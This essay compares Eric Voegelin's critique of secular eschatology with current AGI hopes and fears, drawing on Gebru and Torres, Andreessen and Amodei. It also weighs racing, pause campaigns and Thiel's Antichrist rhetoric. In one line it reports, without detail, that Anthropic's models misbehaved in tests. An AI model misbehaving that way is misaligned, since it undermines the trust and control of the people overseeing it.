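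Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should be trying to build AGI. Part of their argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on the paper's historical claims. Engineers make a product safe by deciding what it is for and then testing whether it does that safely. A system meant to do everything has no defined set of uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A general-purpose computer has no defined use either, and engineers manage by testing the programs that run on it. But that approach works only where someone can separate the uses and restrict the system to them, which is the kind of limit Gebru and Torres are asking for.

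They also describe harm that is already happening. Developers exploit workers, use a great deal of energy and collect datasets too large to document. Marginalized people suffer much of the harm. Companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future, which draws attention away from what their products do now.

### Injustice or ignorance

Like Voegelin, Gebru and Torres trace a modern belief to disreputable origins and think a promised end leads people to excuse harm along the way. Their lineage is shorter and better documented than his, since several of the people in it knew one another and their mailing lists survive. But neither lineage can show that the belief it traces is false.

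Voegelin's objection to AGI utopianism, unlike Gebru and Torres's, rests on nobody being able to know that a glorious future is coming. Proof would defeat his objection, but Gebru and Torres would still ask who is harmed in creating that future and who will be let into it. *Whose Safety?* takes up the second question, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" these utopias promise to liberate leaves out Black and marginalized people. Voegelin's objection would remain even if AI companies removed most of the present harm by treating their workers well, using little energy and answering for their mistakes.

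The two critiques are most alike in their objections to longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If a project had one chance in 10^40 of securing that future, its expected benefit would be 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Almost any present sacrifice looks small beside that. Torres asks what could be ruled out when the stakes are so high. A follower of Voegelin would ask how anyone arrived at the one in 10^40. Longtermists can correctly reply that they deal in probabilities and never claimed to know how history ends. That only partly answers the objection, because the conclusion depends entirely on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

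Accelerationists reason similarly, but about nearer-term stakes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, written by a defender of effective altruism, tries to apply the genealogical method to the critics. It argues that what Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, repeats theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Voegelin was writing in that period, so the argument may have some merit. But tracing the origins of the critics' ideas doesn't refute them if longtermism can't be refuted that way.

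### One bundle or several?

Many critics of the acronym TESCREAL think it lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything. It groups James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, with free-market Extropians, for example. Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in a 2023 essay with "Conspiracy Theories" in its title, and they returned to the question in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

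In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan argues in detail that a single ideology doesn't explain much if it leads to opposite positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, thinks that AGI built with our present understanding would kill everyone, and he wants research to stop. Andreessen thinks that stopping it would kill people. Members also don't necessarily accept every part of the ideology. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Brennan also denies that these movements act on their most alarming thought experiments. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and large funders in effective altruism support projects for people alive today as well as for the far future.

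Torres had answered part of this in the Truthdig article. On their account, the seven ideologies grew out of one another, like suburbs that have merged into one city, and the same people kept turning up in each. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of them. This definition is so loose that it would include someone who reads LessWrong and gives money for malaria nets but has no opinion about the end of history. Overlapping membership is evidence of a social network, but people in the same network can be bitter opponents.

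Torres's better answer is that the opponents share premises, which Brennan largely grants. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take liberal democracy for granted. The acronym is useful to an outsider who wants to follow the debate, but much less useful for judging a particular person. The difference between the two camps also matters, since one wants the machines built and the other wants a ban. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky on that question than either is to Andreessen.

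### When the forecast looks like a prophecy

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, criticizes both the hopeful and the fearful versions of the belief. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks what he calls the ideology of technological salvation. He argues that its promises are false, which the historians of religion mostly do not do. He points out that exponential trends end and that space is a terrible place to live. He is less persuasive on the pessimists. In an article that Religion News Service quotes, he writes that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation, since both make the technology sound all-powerful. That may be true, but a warning that helps a company's share price can still be correct.

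Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a six-step pattern in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue, and a utopia. In Thelot's AI version, bodies are frail, technology will free us from them, people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, the researcher who solves the problem saves us, and abundance follows. Like Gebru and Torres, Thelot asks who gets to be saved, and answers that it will be those who can afford the technology.

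Thelot creates part of the fit by combining two stories. The frail bodies and the final abundance come from the optimists, while the pessimists' story usually ends at the fourth step with everybody dead. Thelot then infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, because a warning can fit the pattern and still be true. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for Earth would fit most of the pattern, and the astronomers who announced it would still be right.

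By 2005, Kurzweil had met a version of this criticism from the writer George Gilder, who described his views as offering a substitute to people who had lost their faith. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil granted the similarities but said he had come to his position by studying technological trends, because he wanted to time his inventions well. His answer is an example of Blumenberg's point that resemblance doesn't prove inheritance. Brennan goes further and says that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, and comparisons with the Book of Revelation can't settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks AI may drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate.

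The resemblance is still a reason to look harder at the evidence for a forecast. Thelot mentions a list of more than two hundred failed predictions of the end. Any such list can contain only failures, because nobody would survive a correct prediction to record it, but it does show how readily people make these predictions without good evidence. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so his singularity would arrive when he was about 97, an age he could conceivably reach. This raises the suspicion that forecasters place the event just inside their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on a collection of AI predictions that gave dates, and found no general tendency to do so. They did find that a large share of the predictions put the event fifteen to twenty-five years away, whenever the forecaster was writing.

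Wishful thinking explains the hopeful forecasts better than the fearful ones, since few people want to be killed by a machine. But the fearful forecasts may flatter the people who make them. Torres observes that many people in these movements think they are literally saving the world, and in Thelot's pattern the researcher is the saviour. Seeing themselves this way gives people a motive to overrate the danger, which is a reason to give more weight to those who would gain nothing if the danger were real.

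## Voegelin's charge against accelerationists and AI companies

Few people who call AI belief a religion cite Voegelin, and those who do write mostly for conservative or Christian magazines. One of the earlier essays, VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines*, from about 2017, traces the ancestry of transhumanism, starting with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that human minds were joining into a layer of thought around the earth, the noosphere, which would evolve towards union in Christ at an "Omega Point". The physicist Frank Tipler later took over the term "Omega Point", and John Perry Barlow, who popularized the word "cyberspace", drew heavily on Teilhard. These borrowings are better evidence of influence than Voegelin ever produced for the line of descent he proposed.

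The essay's case against Kurzweil is weaker. It traces a line from the novelist Olaf Stapledon to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who knew Stapledon's work, and from Good to Kurzweil, who may never have read Stapledon. In 1965 Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can design better machines. Readers can assess that argument without knowing whether Stapledon influenced him.

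In VoegelinView's *Technological Religions*, the sociologist Paul O'Connor argues that political movements have largely stopped promising a perfect future and now mostly assign blame, so believers in an immanent eschaton are now found in Silicon Valley. He suggests that computers attract hopes that steam engines never did because older machines extended the body, while computers extend memory and reasoning, which people have long associated with the soul.

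O'Connor's evidence is uneven. He cites Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2017 to worship an AI godhead. The church is certainly an example of AI religion, but it is little evidence of what the staff of an AI company believe. He also claims that every attempt at heaven on earth has ended in a totalitarian hell. One counterexample is the Oneida Community, a group of nineteenth-century American Christians who tried to live in God's kingdom on earth and whose community became a silverware company.

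Joshua Pauling, a Lutheran pastor, writes about digital immortality in VoegelinView's *Voegelin and our Technological Moment*. The Terasem Movement, for example, wants to collect enough data about a person in a "mindfile" for future software to recreate that person's consciousness. Pauling sees this as the Christian hope of immortality reduced to binary code. Voegelin's phrase fits this project well, since Christians expect life without death only beyond history. However, a mindfile offers at most a very long life, because it depends on people maintaining the computer.

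*The Singularity Has Already Happened*, published in First Things, mentions Voegelin in one sentence and takes most of its argument from the theorist René Girard. Girard held that the Crucifixion exposed the innocence of scapegoats and so cleared the way for scientific explanation. On this view, the only true singularity was the Incarnation. That puts the decisive event inside history, which is closer to Bultmann's position than to Voegelin's in 1952.

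In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the AI industry was gambling with people's lives, and two colleagues publicly backed him. Gilman (2026) responded in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* with the broadest and most recent version of the charge, applying Voegelin to Silicon Valley's optimists and pessimists alike. Whether they expect "superabundance or extinction, the historical logic is the same", he writes, because a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgment. One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of extinction above ten percent. Gilman mocks that number as made up, and it may be, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at roughly one in ten isn't claiming to know how history ends.

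### The accelerationists' creed

Voegelin's charge is easier to test against accelerationists because they have published a creed. The engineer Guillaume Verdon, posting as "Beff Jezos", announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022, and he admits the announcement was partly a joke. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc's supporters know what they oppose better than what they want. They oppose effective altruists, AI safety campaigners and anyone else they consider a "decel", short for decelerationist. However, e/acc's founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

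In the Techdirt article *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, the former technology executive Mike Brock compares e/acc's talk of inevitability with the Marxist belief that revolution was inevitable. This is close to Voegelin's point, although Brock doesn't cite him. Brock weakens his case by attributing sentences to Marc Andreessen's manifesto that do not appear in it.

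Accelerationism's best-known text, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that free markets and technology, above all AI, can make everything people need abundant. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a harder case because he anticipated the comparison to religion. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel, discusses what could go wrong.

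The table checks all three texts against Voegelin's six features of the gnostic, and then asks whether they promise a final state.

| Feature | Andreessen, 2023 | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dissatisfaction | Yes: "We are being lied to" | Yes, with disease and poverty | Yes, with how lightly policymakers take the risks |
| 2. Blames the world's organization, not people | Mostly: bureaucracy, experts, "bad ideas" | No: "Humans are still a threat to each other" | No: doubts that our institutions have the "maturity" |
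| 3. Salvation from evil is possible | Yes, for every "material problem" | In part: "the defeat of most diseases" | In part: "the risks can be overcome" |
| 4. The order of being will change | In part: "Technological Supermen", but change comes "on the margin" | In part: lifespans of 150, but physical laws are "absolute" | In part: a "rite of passage" for the species |
| 5. Human effort will do it | Yes: "conscious and deliberate propulsion" | Yes: "effort and struggle" | Yes: a "battle plan" |
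| 6. A formula and a prophet | Yes: "I am here to bring the good news" | A formula, perhaps, but he rejects the prophet's role | No: "No one can predict the future with complete confidence" |
| Final state? | No, but a spiral that "never ends" | Almost, once: an "eternal 1991" | No, though the title implies an adulthood |

Andreessen fits all six features at least in part, and the sixth best. He brings good news, which is what "gospel" means, and ends with a list of "patron saints". He calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", which fits Voegelin's later view that alchemy and magic belonged in his account alongside gnosticism. Some of this is surely showmanship, but Andreessen seems serious about his formula, which is to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

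He also wants people to speed up technology in order to "ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil's rule that technological advances speed up further advances. If it were really a law, nobody would need to ensure its fulfillment. *A Glimpse of Sion's Glory* similarly told its readers that Babylon was sure to fall and that they should help pull it down.

Andreessen denies being a utopian. He claims to hold the "Constrained Vision", the economist Thomas Sowell's term for a politics that takes people as they are. He counts More's *Utopia* among his enemies, along with the universal state in which the philosopher Alexandre Kojève thought history would end. The journalist David Meyer disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023).

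In Voegelin's terms, Andreessen is a progressivist, because he believes in continual progress without specifying a final state. But he says the upward spiral of markets and technology will continue "forever", which is also a claim about history as a whole. A few centuries of growth are a reason to expect more growth, but they can't show that it will never stop. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the line he quotes from the physicist David Deutsch, that the future is "open, not predetermined".

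Andreessen's treatment of critics fits Voegelin's account of the dream world, in which believers blame every failure on somebody else. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign", and says people captured by such ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a bitter kind of resentment. He therefore diagnoses readers who worry about AI and offers them very little argument.

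### Where Amodei fits

In the 2024 essay, Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thinks it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". He mostly follows his own advice in the essay, where he lists what would still slow a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": experiments on living cells take time, data may not exist, chaotic systems resist prediction, people have laws and habits, and nothing travels faster than light. Voegelin's dreamers, by contrast, pursue an end without asking whether reality allows it.

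Amodei's medical forecasts are radical but qualified. He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects cancer deaths to fall by perhaps 95 percent, though some rare cancers would persist. Lifespans might double to 150, and further advances might then let people live as long as they like, though he says there is no guarantee that biology permits it. He hopes to fix problems that we now consider "immutable parts of the human condition". Voegelin would have objected to that phrase more than to any other in the essay, but whether ageing is immutable is a question for biologists.

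Two passages do fit the charge. In the first, Amodei hopes that democracies will gain a lasting lead in AI and so bring about an "eternal 1991", in which "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested after the Cold War that liberal democracy was the end point of history. Amodei says this would be very difficult to achieve, but an eternal political order is still a final state. In the second, he writes that democracy and Enlightenment values are "where humanity was already headed", at least as a statistical tendency. This is a more modest claim than a law of history, but it still infers where history is going from a small part of it. His forecasts about medicine don't depend on either passage.

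The later essay has a similar problem in its title. We know adolescence leads to adulthood because we have watched many people grow up, but nobody has watched a civilization do so. That is why the astronomer in the film *Contact*, whom Amodei quotes at the start, wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". The metaphor implies that history has a known form, which Voegelin denied. Amodei's practical proposals, such as taxation and limited regulation, don't depend on the metaphor.

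Amodei makes the religious charge himself when he warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this dismisses anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird. Kelsen made the same complaint about "secular religion", that the label lets critics avoid answering an argument. Amodei does answer the pessimists later in his own essay, where he says they treat a vague argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. He may be wrong, but researchers can investigate this claim.

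### Forecasts, extinction and protopia

Much of what AI believers expect has a date and a description, unlike any meaning of history. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and would be able to prove unsolved theorems. By January 2026 Amodei was reporting that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and Axios was reporting that AI did 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. *Voegelin Among the Machines* had scoffed at the idea of clever machines because its only examples were programs that played chess and Go and a chatbot that had gone badly wrong. People who expect very capable AI can now point to results, but results like these are not evidence that abundance will be permanent, which is the sort of claim Voegelin's argument is about.

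Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, doubts that anyone can see a singularity coming. He told Gilman that language was a singularity, but no caveman could have announced it. He added that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff. He also finds it silly that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all. Kelly calls himself a "protopian". He expects the world to get better slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step and no final state.

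Voegelin's argument about knowledge doesn't apply to this hope, as long as Kelly doesn't say it must come true. Voegelin would probably still have disliked it, since he thought moderate progressives drifted towards the radicals. Kelly's reputation suggests how hard it is to separate the two groups. Andreessen names him as a patron saint, and *Voegelin Among the Machines* counts him among the millenarians for a 1990s book in which, it says, he predicted that humanity would become a single networked whole by 2015.

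The historian Thomas Moynihan offers an objection to Gilman's claim that abundance and extinction have the same logic. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it. After extinction, the dead receive no judgment, and the physical world continues with no one to care about it. Someone who fears extinction therefore doesn't expect an eschaton.

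This holds for people who dread extinction, but less well for those who welcome it. Teilhard wrote that the next stage of intelligence required "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and he saw this as a fulfilment. Moynihan notes that some accelerationists also seem to welcome a future without humans, though he suspects they may just want attention.

Moynihan does think the religious inheritance distorts the debate in one place. Following Blumenberg, he argues that some people now expect aligned AGI to answer the old religious question of what history is for. They imagine humanity reaching an optimal condition and locking it in. He replies that history will continue as long as reasoning beings exist, because they will keep correcting their values, and a value that nobody could revise would not be worth much. He says we should try to make the world "survivable rather than solved".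 This is Voegelin's objection without the theology, and Moynihan admits that an earlier book of his own may have overreached in the same way.

### What the companies do

People's conduct is another test of whether they live in what Voegelin calls a dream world. Andreessen blames his critics, but Amodei sees part of the danger in his own company's products. He writes that Anthropic's models have misbehaved in tests, and that training a model to follow instructions is "more an art than a science". He also says that Anthropic has argued for AI regulation even when this put it at odds with government policy. Speaking up can be an empty gesture, but regulation would also bind Anthropic, so arguing for it could hurt the company.

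Other evidence points the other way. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, the second colleague who backed Coxon, said the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and keep building it because of competition. Gilman also repeats a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about an unnamed AI chief executive. The executive thought governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best available outcome. That story is third-hand, but the statements by Marks and Coxon are public.

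Racing towards something that you think may kill everyone is strange, but it need not be a delusion. Marks explains that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Countries have run arms races for the same reason without expecting the end of history. Amodei similarly calls stopping "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. According to Gilman, the companies each believe that the technology is safer in their own hands than in a competitor's. They can't all be right, and this belief fits Voegelin's critique better than the fear of falling behind does.

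In *Conjuring the End* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz suspects a simpler, financial motive. She describes e/acc and effective altruism as two sides of the same "quasi-spiritual coin" and argues that stories of doom and salvation raise the value of AI companies. If the people telling these stories mainly want investment, they may deserve criticism, but not as gnostics in Voegelin's sense, because his gnostics believe what they say.

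### The charge against those who want to stop

Voegelin's list of "magic operations" also includes propaganda for world peace and world government, so accelerationists can use the list against people who want to halt AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The New Atlantis reports that more than a thousand people signed at first, including leading researchers. The laboratories carried on with this work, which makes the letter look like one of Voegelin's empty declarations. A worldwide halt would need an agreement binding every capable state, and no such agreement exists.

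But states have made such agreements before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Campaigners for a halt also want only to prevent a catastrophe, and would otherwise leave the world as it is, with its diseases and wars. Their position therefore lacks most of the six features in the test. The exception is someone who wants a pause only so that a perfect AGI can arrive later, since that person still seeks the eschaton.

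The investor Peter Thiel has gone further and interpreted the halt through Christian prophecy. Schwarz notes that Thiel praised *apokálypsis*, Greek for "unveiling", in a *Financial Times* article in January 2025. That June, Thiel told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that the Antichrist could take power by constantly talking about Armageddon and existential risk, and that people usually proposed a world government as the answer to such risks. He discussed the Antichrist again in a series of lectures in San Francisco that autumn.

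Thiel's worry that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power is reasonable, but he could express it without mentioning the Antichrist. By adding him, Thiel interprets a dispute about regulation as a possible sign of the last days, and Voegelin credited Augustine with teaching Christians not to read politics that way.
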